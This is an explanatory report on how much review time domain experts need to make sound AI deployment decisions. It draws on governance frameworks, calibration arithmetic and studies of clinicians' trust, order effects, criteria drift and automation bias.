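# How much review time domain experts need to make sound AI deployment decisions

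## What does an expert decide, and what counts as review time?

A deployment decision, or go/no-go decision, is the choice to put an AI system into use, hold it back, or release it with limits. Hospitals make this decision when they consider a program that reads X-rays or drafts clinical notes. AI developers make it before they release a new model, and sometimes before they let their own staff use it. Those in charge often consult domain experts, such as pathologists or biosecurity specialists, who have professional knowledge of the field in which the AI will be used but need not be experts on AI. These experts usually have other work to do, and someone may have set the launch date before they begin. Whether they have enough time depends on what they are judging, what counts as review time, and how serious a mistake would be.

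An expert can approve a system that should have stayed out of use (a wrong go) or reject one that should have been deployed (a wrong no-go). If the program reads X-rays, a wrong go means missed fractures. A wrong no-go is harder to see, but it also harms patients, because they wait longer for a diagnosis that a sound program would have sped up.

### Who makes the decision

In hospitals, a committee or the medical leadership usually makes the final decision. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* (Adesuyi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a pre-launch checklist based on two AI projects at an English general hospital, one for detecting fractures and one for prostate MRI. The department's clinical lead completes it with help from colleagues in patient safety, informatics, data protection and other fields. The checklist has no pass mark, and the hospital's existing governance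 bodies decide whether to launch.

The team also used the list to score its own two projects as they stood at launch. Data protection was complete in both. On local validation (tests on the hospital's own patients), the fracture tool scored 67% and the prostate tool 50%. On monitoring and stop rules, the fracture tool scored 40% and the prostate tool 20%. These figures are rough because the scorers knew the projects and were not blinded. Still, much of the missing work takes clinicians' time.

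Organizations sometimes reject an AI tool for reasons unrelated to how well it performs. In *Avoiding Missteps* (2026), a guide from the American Hospital Association, the chief information officer of CommonSpirit Health, a chain of 150 hospitals, says a 25-member committee dropped the supplier of an AI scribe, a tool that drafts notes from consultations. The supplier could not meet the chain's requirements on patient data, so more expert time spent reviewing the notes would not have changed the decision. Clinical experts on such committees have a narrower job. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a systematic review, describes it as advising on the accuracy of the output and the needs of their field.

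At a developer, more senior people make the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive or a designee makes the go/no-go decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but it cannot block a release by withholding its view. The board can reverse the decision. Domain experts contribute earlier by writing test questions, for instance on how to fix a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong, and by red-teaming, a deliberate search for harmful or wrong behaviour in a system. The advisory group may also ask outside specialists for an opinion, which OpenAI treats as one part of the evidence. These arrangements may change, as OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

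Anthropic gives its own subject experts a larger role. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, they draft a Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what follows from it. When the company conducts a full outside review, it asks the reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving the report. The two executives will normally have approved the report by then, so the comments come too late to inform their decision. The company says it usually seeks some outside feedback before approval and wants to move the full review earlier. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, says investors should ask how a disagreement among management, the board and the trust that oversees the company would end.

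So the expert in either setting mostly supplies an estimate, and somebody else weighs it against money, deadlines and the interests of users.

### Minutes, person-hours and days

People use "review time" for quantities that can differ enormously. Minutes per case is the time an expert spends on one X-ray or one conversation with a model. Person-hours are the total working time that everyone involved spends on a review. The access window is the calendar time a tester has to use a model before the decision.

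In one invented review, a hospital gets a six-week trial of a fracture detector. Two radiologists look at 60 X-rays each, spending four minutes on each X-ray, and then return to their usual work. In a second invented review, a developer gives five biosecurity specialists a new model for three eight-hour days, and each conversation with the model takes about 40 minutes.

| | Time per case | Cases | Person-hours | Access window |
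|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 4 minutes | 120 | 8 | 6 weeks |
| Developer | 40 minutes | 180 | 120 | 3 days |

The hospital's six-week review window is fourteen times as long as the developer's, but its reviewers do only one fifteenth as much work in it. Doubling the window to twelve weeks would not increase that work unless somebody also freed the radiologists from other duties. The developer's biosecurity specialists already work full days, so the length of their window limits how much they can review.

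Published figures need the same care, because some are in person-hours and others are meeting lengths or calendar periods. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a one-hour session in which physicians from several specialties reviewed a hospital's AI tool before launch. If ten physicians came, the session took ten person-hours, and several of the physicians had been involved since the early design. Anthropic's 30 days for outside reviewers is a calendar period, in which a reviewer could do two days' work or twenty. In 2024 the company lengthened the interval between its model evaluations from three months to six, to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation" (Anthropic, 2026). Elicitation is the work of drawing out what a model can do, and the longer interval improves it only if staff use the extra months. Auditors of hospital models at Stanford counted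 person-hours, while accounts of outside testing at frontier developers more often give access windows. Converting an access window into person-hours requires knowing how many people worked and for how long.

### One output or a whole system

A radiologist who checks an AI program's mark on a single X-ray is judging an output, and has to decide only whether that mark is right. Advising on whether to buy the program means judging a system, which requires estimating its failure rate, the share of cases in the intended use on which it makes an error that matters. Most of those cases have not happened yet. Being good at the first task does not guarantee being good at the second. An expert can be right about every X-ray in a demonstration and still be wrong about the program, because the supplier chose easy X-rays or showed too few.

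The system also includes the people around it. Adesuyi and colleagues separate offline validation, in which staff run a model on stored X-rays, from operational evaluation, in which clinicians use it in their normal work. During the fracture project, they noted automation bias in borderline cases, in which people followed a wrong AI output when their own judgment was or would have been right. They also found no clear procedure for when the clinician and the AI disagreed. Testing on stored images would have revealed neither problem. In a silent trial, a hospital runs the model on live cases but hides its output from the staff who make the decisions. This is closer to real use and can expose problems with new patients or equipment, but it cannot show what staff will do with the output.

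Experts at an AI developer often face a different question, which is whether the model can do something dangerous at all. One of OpenAI's thresholds is whether a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. One convincing demonstration is strong evidence that it can, but failing to get one is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a more skilled tester might have succeeded. OpenAI therefore treats any one-time attempt to draw out a capability as a lower bound on what the model can do. Ruling a capability out gets harder as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that this required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

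Testers also may not get the released product. They may get a checkpoint, which is a version of the model saved at some point in its training, or a variant that the developer has altered so that it rarely refuses requests. Such a variant is useful for measuring what the model can do, but testing it reveals little about how the released version will behave.

### Trust, reliance and calibrated judgment

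Trust is what a person believes or reports about a system, while reliance is whether they act on its output. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by observing behavior, such as how often people change their answer after seeing the AI's. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the most widely used trust questionnaire on 1,485 people who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI at work. The answers fitted two separate factors, trust and distrust, better than a single scale from one to the other. A physician might therefore think well of a program in general while being wary of it, which a single trust score would hide.

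A person can also trust a system more or less than its quality warrants. Scharowski and colleagues, following earlier work, call trust calibrated when it matches how good the system is. A deployment decision requires a more exact kind of calibration, in which the stated confidence matches how often the judgment turns out right. Suppose an expert declares 50 systems acceptable, each with 80% confidence. The expert is calibrated at that level if 40 of them prove acceptable, and overconfident if only 30 do.

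However, calibration alone is not enough. If 70% of candidate systems are acceptable, an expert who gives every system a 70% chance of being acceptable is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish the good systems from the bad. Review time should enable experts to give some systems a 95% chance and others 20%, while remaining well calibrated.

Model calibration is a property of the AI, not the expert. If a hospital's model gives a group of patients a 20% risk of sepsis and about 20% of them develop it, the model is calibrated for that group. An expert can still be far too confident about the merits of a well-calibrated model.

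### When is an expert sure enough?

How confident the expert must be depends on the two kinds of mistake. Let G be the cost of a wrong go and N the cost of a wrong no-go, each measured against the right decision, and let p be the probability that the system is acceptable. Releasing the system does damage only if it is unacceptable, so the expected cost of release is (1 − p) × G. Holding it back does damage only if it is acceptable, so the expected cost of holding back is p × N. Release is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × G is less than p × N, which rearranges to

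p > G / (G + N).

The threshold depends only on how bad a wrong go is relative to a wrong no-go. If they are equally bad, a go needs only better than even odds of being right. If a wrong go is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9.

Suppose an expert says "95%" about each of 100 systems, but only 80 are acceptable. The hospital releases them all because 95% is above the threshold. The results below use N as the unit of loss, with G equal to 9.

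| Acceptable systems out of 100 | Cost of releasing all | Cost of holding all back |
|---|---|---|
| 95, as the expert believes | 5 × 9 = 45 | 95 |
| 80, as it turns out | 20 × 9 = 180 | 80 |

If the expert were calibrated, releasing everything would be the right policy. Because the expert is overconfident, that policy produces more than twice the loss of releasing nothing. The same overconfidence would do no harm if G were only three times N, because the threshold would then be 0.75, below both the stated 95% and the true 80%. Miscalibration leads to a wrong choice when the threshold falls between the expert's stated confidence and actual accuracy.

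An expert who is only fairly sure that the program is sound may do better to recommend release with limits than full release or none. For example, confining the program to one department and having a radiologist read every film first might cut the loss from releasing an unsound program from 9 to 2, but give up 0.3 of the benefit if the program is sound. If the true probability that it is sound is 80%, the expected loss with these limits is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.64, compared with 0.8 for holding the program back and 1.8 for full release.

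Few organisations use explicit figures like these. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Anthropic commits to explaining whether the benefits justify the risks. Part of N can be estimated. Sharma proposes that a company's finance chief calculate what a 90-day delay would cost before anyone approves a launch. G is much harder to estimate. OpenAI's framework concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. If G were a thousand times N, the threshold would be about 0.999, and no expert has a long enough record of such verdicts to show that they are right 99.9% of the time when they say they are "99.9% sure".

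### Direct evidence and inference

Researchers have studied parts of the question directly. Experiments show how people accept or reject single AI outputs, with and without time pressure. A few hospital teams have recorded the hours they spent auditing a model. Studies of drug and patent review show how deadlines affect decisions about whole products, though these studies don't cover AI.

Few studies have given experts different amounts of time, asked them for a go/no-go verdict on a system, and later compared the verdict with the system's failure rate in use. Adesuyi and colleagues did not measure how long their checklist takes, and they have yet to test whether it predicts safer launches. Interview studies provide little of this evidence. In *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Kuo, Freethy and colleagues (2024) reviewed 44 studies, with 689 people in interviews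 and 402 in focus groups. They found too few healthcare leaders among the participants, although leaders make or approve deployment decisions. Many participants were discussing hypothetical AI.

Any estimate of the hours experts need to make a sound decision is therefore partly an inference, either from reviews of single outputs to reviews of whole systems, or from reviews of drugs and patents to reviews of AI. The first inference deserves more suspicion, because an expert's speed and accuracy on individual cases are weak evidence that they have seen enough cases, or the right ones.

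## How quickly do people form a view of an AI system, and does the view change?

People form an opinion of an AI system within minutes of first using it, and sometimes before it has produced any output. Later evidence can change that opinion, but how much depends on what they saw first and whether they can recognise a mistake. Most of the evidence for this comes from experiments in which people look at a series of outputs and then rate the whole system. This is closer to a deployment decision than checking a single output, but none of the experiments asked for a go/no-go verdict, and many participants were students.

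### Before the first output

Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, gave 42 students feedback on a practice job interview each had done some days earlier. The students believed the feedback came from an AI, but researchers had scored every interview by hand in the same way. Only the introduction to the supposed AI differed. Half the students read that a graduate student had built the model from 150 interview transcripts, and the rest read that it came from Meta and had learned from 63 million news articles.

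Students who thought the model came from Meta relied on it more. They agreed more with its scores and, when they rated their own interview answers again, shifted further towards its ratings. Their reported trust was not significantly higher, though with 42 people a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

All the students had to pass a quiz on the description before continuing, so it probably influenced them more than a supplier's brochure would influence a busy radiologist. But an expert who sits through the supplier's presentation before testing a program is in much the same position as these students.

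### Errors first or errors last

*The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) tested how the order of outputs affects people with different levels of knowledge. The study recruited 116 people and analysed the answers of 111. About half were novices, mostly computing students. The rest had at least a year of university coursework in entomology, and some worked in that or a related field.

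Each participant looked at 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods. Each photograph came with a name for the animal, supposedly from an AI classifier, and a map highlighting the parts of the picture that had led to the name. There was no classifier; an entomologist on the team had prepared the names and maps. Of the 40 names, 21 were wrong on purpose, so the simulated system was right 47.5% of the time. Participants rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7 after every five images. The session took roughly 20 minutes.

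Everyone saw the same 40 images. Half of each group saw the 19 correct names first and then the 21 errors, while the other half saw all the errors first.

Whether they saw the classifier's correct names or its errors first made no significant difference to the novices. They trusted it either way and overestimated its accuracy, probably because they could not tell a wrong name from a right one. Order mattered a great deal for people with training. Those who saw correct names first began with high trust and lowered it as errors appeared. Those who saw errors first began with low trust, and 19 correct names in a row raised it only slightly.

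The participants' comments fit the ratings. Of the 28 trained people who saw correct names first, 21 wrote that their trust had fallen, as it should have. Of the 27 who saw errors first, only 8 reported a rise. Eleven wrote that they did not trust the system at all, and five said their trust had dropped, although the classifier was improving. One person noticed the improvement but was still put off by the early errors, because "the misidentifications it made were too scandalous".

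A senior pathologist has far more training than a year of coursework. Hospitals also rarely consider a program that is wrong half the time, and a real program's errors would not come in one block. The effect is therefore probably smaller in an actual review, but a reviewer who sees only 20 cases can easily encounter two or three errors near the start by chance.

Expertise may matter here mainly because it lets people notice errors. *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 110 students used an AI video-search tool to check whether kitchen staff were following a list of rules, such as a limit on how often they used pineapples. Four rules involved things the tool recognised well, and four involved things it recognised badly. The students could catch mistakes without training because they could watch the videos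 themselves. This time, the order of the rules did affect novices.

Students who saw the tool's strengths first misjudged more of the rules, which the researchers attribute to automation bias. Students who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated how well the tool did where it was strong. The effect on mistakes was modest, with order accounting for about 6% of the variation. This creates a tradeoff for anyone planning a review, because the order that gave people a better estimate of the tool's strengths also led them to use it less carefully.

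### A simple model of updating

Some arithmetic shows how the order of cases can change a verdict. Suppose a reviewer keeps a running estimate of how often a system is right and revises it after each case:

new estimate = old estimate + step × (result − old estimate)

The result is 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the step is 1 for the first case, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, the estimate is the plain average of the results so far. Every case then has equal weight, so the order of the cases doesn't affect the final estimate.

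If the step shrinks faster than that, early cases count more than later ones. Suppose each case counts 5% less than the one before it, so the first counts about seven times as much as the fortieth. The table applies this rule to the 40 insect images. It also includes a reviewer who discounts later cases in the same way and counts every error three times. The 5% and the factor of three are invented for illustration.

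| How the reviewer weighs the 40 cases | Final estimate, correct answers first | Final estimate, errors first |
|---|---|---|
| All cases equally | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Each case 5% less than the last | 71% | 24% |
| Each case 5% less than the last, errors count triple | 45% | 10% |

Extra weight on early cases creates a symmetric order effect, in which the reviewer's estimate ends up about as far above the truth in one order as below it in the other. The trained participants did not show this symmetry, because their opinion of the system fell when errors followed successes but hardly rose when successes followed errors. Adding extra weight on errors reproduces that pattern. A reviewer can also get close to the truth by luck, as in the last row, where two distortions happen to cancel and give 45%.

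A reviewer who weighs all cases equally will still give higher ratings on average when the correct answers come first, because the early ratings rest only on the early cases. For the insect images, this reviewer's eight running estimates would average 80% in one order and 17% in the other, even though both end at 47.5%. A gap in average trust is therefore weak evidence that first impressions last. Nourani and colleagues have better evidence, because they also asked participants to estimate the classifier's accuracy at the end, when everybody had seen the same 40 names. The trained participants' estimates still differed by order.

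An early view can also take a long time to correct. Suppose a system fails the first five cases in a review through bad luck, then gets every later case right. A reviewer who weighs all cases equally needs 20 successes to reach an estimate of 80%, and one who counts errors triple needs 60. A reviewer who gives each case 5% less weight than the one before never reaches 80%, because the five failures keep about 23% of the total weight however many cases follow. More review time would help the reviewer who weighs cases equally but would do little for the one who discounts later cases. The choice of opening cases matters more for that reviewer, which is one reason to shuffle them.

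### Trust over several sessions

People who distrust a tool may also stop looking at what it does. *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) followed 201 online workers through three sessions in a week. In each session they searched twice for a house that met a list of requirements, and they could ask an AI adviser for a suggestion. The advice within a session was either all right or all wrong, and each of the eight groups got a different sequence of right and wrong sessions. Among people who got wrong advice throughout, the share who opened the adviser fell from 54% on the first search to 29% on the last, so most of them would not have noticed if the advice had then improved.

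Trust mostly rose or fell slowly, and it could recover. When people got wrong advice in the first session and right advice in the next two, their trust in the adviser rose after each good session. Their average trust over the week was not significantly lower than that of people whose one bad session came later.

The researchers also found that a single good session raised average trust more when it came first than when it came last, which they take as a sign of how much first impressions matter. But someone who weighed all the advice equally would show the same gap, because a good first session affects all three trust ratings and a good last session affects only one.

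"Slowly" here means over days. With two searches per session, nobody could get advice on more than six searches in the week. The experiment cannot show whether people needed days to develop trust or only needed more cases. In another experiment, *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2023), people estimated jail terms for 20 criminal cases with an AI's advice, and they trusted an accurate model significantly more than an inaccurate one.

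### Learning with immediate feedback

People can revise their view of an AI quickly when they learn after every case whether it was right. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with 200 people over 50 rounds, which took about nine minutes. In each round, an AI named the colour with the most dots in a short animation and stated how confident it was. Participants judged whether the AI was right and then learned the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could learn only how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. The AI was right half the time, and for one group it was wrong more often when it stated high confidence than when it stated low confidence.

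| The AI's stated confidence | Participants' accuracy, rounds 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

The average for the reversed condition combines two groups that behaved differently. Li and Steyvers counted people as learners if they got more than 60% right over the last 20 rounds. In the reversed condition, 44% did not learn, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. The non-learners ended up ignoring the confidence figure, while the learners worked out that they should read it the other way round.

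To explain this, Li and Steyvers fitted a more detailed version of the updating rule. Let c be the confidence that the AI states and v the chance that the participant gives it of being right. Then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c)).

Here b is the participant's general trust in the AI, and w is how much weight the participant gives to its stated confidence. After each round, b changes by a learning rate times the surprise, which is the result (1 or 0) minus v. The weight w changes the same way, except that very high or very low confidence produces a bigger change.

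Participants' general trust in the AI, b, started at about 0.6 on average, which means they expected it to be right 65% of the time when it claimed 50% confidence. Suppose the AI now claims 90% confidence and is wrong. A participant with average starting values would have given it an 89% chance of being right, so the surprise is −0.89. In the overconfident-AI condition, the learning rate for general trust after an error was 0.46, so general trust drops by 0.46 × 0.89, from 0.6 to 0.19. The next time the AI claims 50% confidence, the participant expects it to be right 55% of the time, ten percentage points less than before the error.

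In this model the learning rates stay fixed, so later cases continue to change people's opinions. When the AI was underconfident, its correct answers changed people's general trust more than its errors did. People seem to have learned most from the answers that were most informative about that particular AI.

The trained participants' views in the insect experiment were much harder to change, plausibly because nobody told them which names were right. Expert reviewers often lack this feedback too, because the true diagnosis behind a scan may take weeks to emerge, and specialists can still disagree about it. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing. Their participants also couldn't check the AI for themselves, as a domain expert usually can.

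### Clinicians and other professionals

Clinicians can lower their trust after a single case. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and 9 physicians to judge AI advice on 21 invented patients, with feedback after each one. Each of the two series of patients began with four pieces of correct advice followed by an error. In one series, average trust on a seven-point scale rose from 5.04 to 5.38 over the first four patients, then fell to 3.56 at the fifth. The clinicians gave that rating before they learned that the advice was wrong, so many had noticed a problem themselves. Even so, 28 of the 68 accepted the advice.

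Trust then ended at 3.21 in one series. In the other, it had also dropped to about 3.5 at the first error, but it ended at 4.32. The series differed in their patients, in where the later errors fell and in whether there was a time limit, so it is unclear why the final trust levels differed. Over the whole exercise the clinicians accepted half of the wrong advice, so a drop in trust is a poor predictor of what people will do next.

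Professionals may also start out too hopeful. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers rated their trust at 3.9 out of 5 before seeing any of the AI's output. Their average rating was 3.0 while they worked through three examinations with it, and 3.2 at the end. Some left before the final rating, but the early fall is large for three examinations.

Studies that cover months rely mostly on interviews. For *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* (2026), Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues carried out 43 interviews with staff at a public hospital in Brisbane about an AI tool that flags possible problems on chest CT scans. The interviews took place in the year before the tool arrived, during its eight-week rollout and in the year afterwards. Before the rollout, staff were curious and willing to use the tool. During the rollout,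 trust fell because the tool was inconsistent and raised false alarms. A year on, some radiologists had settled into using it as a second check after their own reading, while others ignored it.

Four radiologists at this hospital tried the tool in 2021, before the full rollout, and informally reported good experiences. Their favourable view did not predict what the department would think after weeks of ordinary work, and the department would have given a different verdict again in the eighth week. Only nine people gave more than one interview, so part of the apparent change may come from different people being interviewed at different times.

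Opinions can also improve. Clinicians at Penda Health in Kenya were fearful and sceptical of an AI consultation tool at first but grew more confident over time, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. They had training and support from colleagues, and the tool became easier to use, so for some of them both the early scepticism and the later confidence may have been justified. *The dynamics of trust and reliance in human AI interactions*, a dissertation by Patricia Kahr, includes interviews with logistics professionals who had used an AI planning tool for several years. Their trust grew even though they knew the tool was imperfect, according to the summary of that work in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026). Such interviews may miss people who gave up on a tool early.

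Whether people's trust in a tool rises or falls can depend on how long they have used it. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) surveyed students before and after their first use of an AI assistant, and again after a longer period. After the first use, 49% reported more trust and 17% reported less. Over the longer period, 39% reported more trust and 37% reported less.

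Long use seems to teach people where a tool fails as well as how much to trust it, though the view they settle on can still be inaccurate. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists describe learning which findings a chest X-ray program tends to get wrong and rechecking those more carefully. This kind of knowledge matters when someone has to decide what limits to put on a release. Two experts might give a program the same overall score while only one knows that it misses fractures in children.

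### When the standard changes

The reviewer's standard can also change during a review. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine people with coding skills grade a language model's attempts to pick out names from tweets. Five of the nine changed what they counted as a failure as they read, which the researchers call criteria drift. People added criteria when they met new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. For instance, two of them began by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, they wanted to pass answers that were mostly proper nouns.

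The graders needed criteria to grade with, but they also had to do some grading to discover what their criteria were. One said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it". Another thought everybody should have to look at 20 examples before choosing any criteria, but some people in the study stopped after grading 10.

A failure rate can be misleading if the expert's grading standard drifts during the review. Suppose an expert grades 40 outputs, and in each half of the set, 10 of the 20 outputs fail a strict standard and 4 fail a looser one. If the expert moves from the strict standard to the looser one halfway through, they record 14 failures out of 40, or 35%. The strict standard would have given 50% and the looser one 20%. The system also appears to improve halfway through, although only the grading changed.

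Domain experts also change their criteria after seeing a system's output. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), experts first wrote criteria from their own knowledge, then tended to add ones about formatting and readability once they had seen outputs. The paper raises the question of whether such changes are genuine or only reactions to the particular outputs the experts happened to see. The difference matters for a deployment decision. If the outputs remind a pharmacist that a dose needs a unit, adding that criterion improves the review. But a pharmacist who stops requiring every dose to be correct, because the model keeps getting some wrong, will approve the errors the review was meant to find.

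More time may not make the criteria settle. Shankar and colleagues doubted that an hour or two of grading would have been enough, because people were adapting their criteria to the model's behaviour. A new version of the model could restart this process, a particular problem for experts who test a checkpoint rather than the released system. More recently, *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes a scoring tool that builds its criteria from outputs people have already looked at, on the grounds that people cannot state all their criteria in advance.

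Shankar and colleagues suggest that people reassess earlier outputs once their criteria have changed. A plan for a single pass through the cases leaves out the expert time this takes. At four minutes a case, regrading the first 20 cases adds 80 minutes for each reviewer.

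## Are experts' judgments of AI systems calibrated?

Experts' judgments of AI systems are only partly calibrated. When experts judge single outputs, they accept right advice more often than wrong advice, but they still accept many errors, and their confidence often rests on poor signs that the AI is right. There is much less evidence about judgments of whole systems, and most of it comes from lay people, who tend to assume that an AI that is good at one task will also be good at the tasks a person with that skill would do well. The experiments in this section had either no time limit or a fairly generous one, so haste probably explains little of the results.

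### Right and wrong advice on single cases

Wrong advice misled clinicians before language models were in use. Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice written by people and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whether or not it carried the AI label, according to the summary in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). Part of the problem is therefore how people treat advice from any source.

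Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in mammography. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes their experiment, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a randomised study, also from 2023, in which Jabbour and colleagues found that a systematically biased AI made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and that visual explanations of its advice did not remove the harm.

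Trials with language models have since found the same kind of harm. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to work through six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI and checking its output. Half could consult ordinary ChatGPT recommendations, while the other half could consult recommendations with errors deliberately inserted in three of the six cases. Average diagnostic scores were 84.9% with the sound advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

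That average understates the damage done by a wrong recommendation. Only half the cases contained one, so if the other half were unaffected, the loss on a case with wrong advice was about 28 points. About 30% of the participants never consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among those who did was probably larger. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped, only that wrong recommendations still did a lot of harm after it.

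In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) relied on the AI's own errors instead of planting any. They recruited 46 physicians working in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw answers from an AI system called CORA, with passages from guidelines and a textbook, and could revise their own answers. The physicians were not told which answers were right. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

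The physicians also judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and this judgment largely determined whether they kept their own. When CORA was wrong and they had been right, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no supporting passage, but in only 8 of 23 where they saw at least one. The samples are small, and the researchers did not control which passages looked supportive. Relying on such passages was sensible on average, since CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters saw support and on 66% of the others. However, physicians who rely on them will still tend to miss the errors that look well supported.

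How the AI presents its answer also matters. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 20 cases to 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' experience. Some worked alone, and the rest saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. The ranges in the table cover cases where GPT-4's explanation was right and cases where it was wrong.

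| Format of the advice | Radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right | Radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those who worked alone, while the other two formats did not significantly improve scores. Some of this advantage may come from better advice, because GPT-4 got four cases wrong when it reasoned step by step and seven when it ranked five diagnoses. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases on which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the advantage was no longer significant. The radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful, so a hospital deciding which one to buy would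 have learned little from their ratings about which one improved their diagnoses.

### Seniority and stated confidence

Few of these trials recorded how sure experts said they were. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) did so with a rating scale from "certainly not present" to "certainly present". Nine radiologists read 20 scans of the brain's blood vessels twice, at least four weeks apart, once with an AI program that marks possible aneurysms and once without. Half the scans had at least one false mark.

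| Readers (three in each group) | Certain there was no aneurysm, without the AI | Certain there was no aneurysm, with the AI's false mark |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The false marks removed most of the residents' well-founded certainty but did not affect the neuroradiologists'. Readers who chose the two unsure ratings more often were also less accurate, so their doubts were informative. Each group had only three people, so one unusual reader could change these results, but other work has found similar differences by expertise. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when an output is hard to check. In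 *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, mainly residents and less experienced readers changed their assessments after seeing the AI's.

Experts can also gain from a tool without becoming careless. In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, radiologists found more liver metastases with AI without raising more false alarms, which the researchers take as a sign that the radiologists used its output appropriately. Seniority helps a good deal, but the very experienced readers in Dratsch's study still got more than half the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

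Kim's readers were skilled at judging the program's individual marks, but many assumed that its maker must have tuned it to catch nearly every aneurysm, and they worried little about the ones it might miss. Before they began, they had seen five example scans, all of which the program got right.

### When experts trust a good system too little

Experts also reject good advice, and in Chanda's study this led to more wrong answers than accepting bad advice did. In the 171 cases where CORA was right and the physician was wrong, the physician adopted CORA's answer in 110 and rejected it in 61. In the 48 cases where the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 and switched to the wrong one in 17. The physicians therefore ended up with the right answer in 64% of these 219 disagreements. They would have been right in 78% if they had always adopted CORA's answer.

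In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians also gained little from a language model that did better alone. Fifty physicians, about half of them residents, had an hour for up to six cases. Those with access to the model scored 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. Some of the gap may reflect how the physicians questioned the model rather than distrust of its answers. GPT-4 alone also outperformed every group of radiologists in the trial by Spitzer and colleagues.

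Medical Economics reports that an August 2026 essay in JAMA argued that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together. If so, a physician's disagreement with such a system is weak evidence against it, and a review that treats every disagreement as an AI error will lead to wrong decisions not to deploy.

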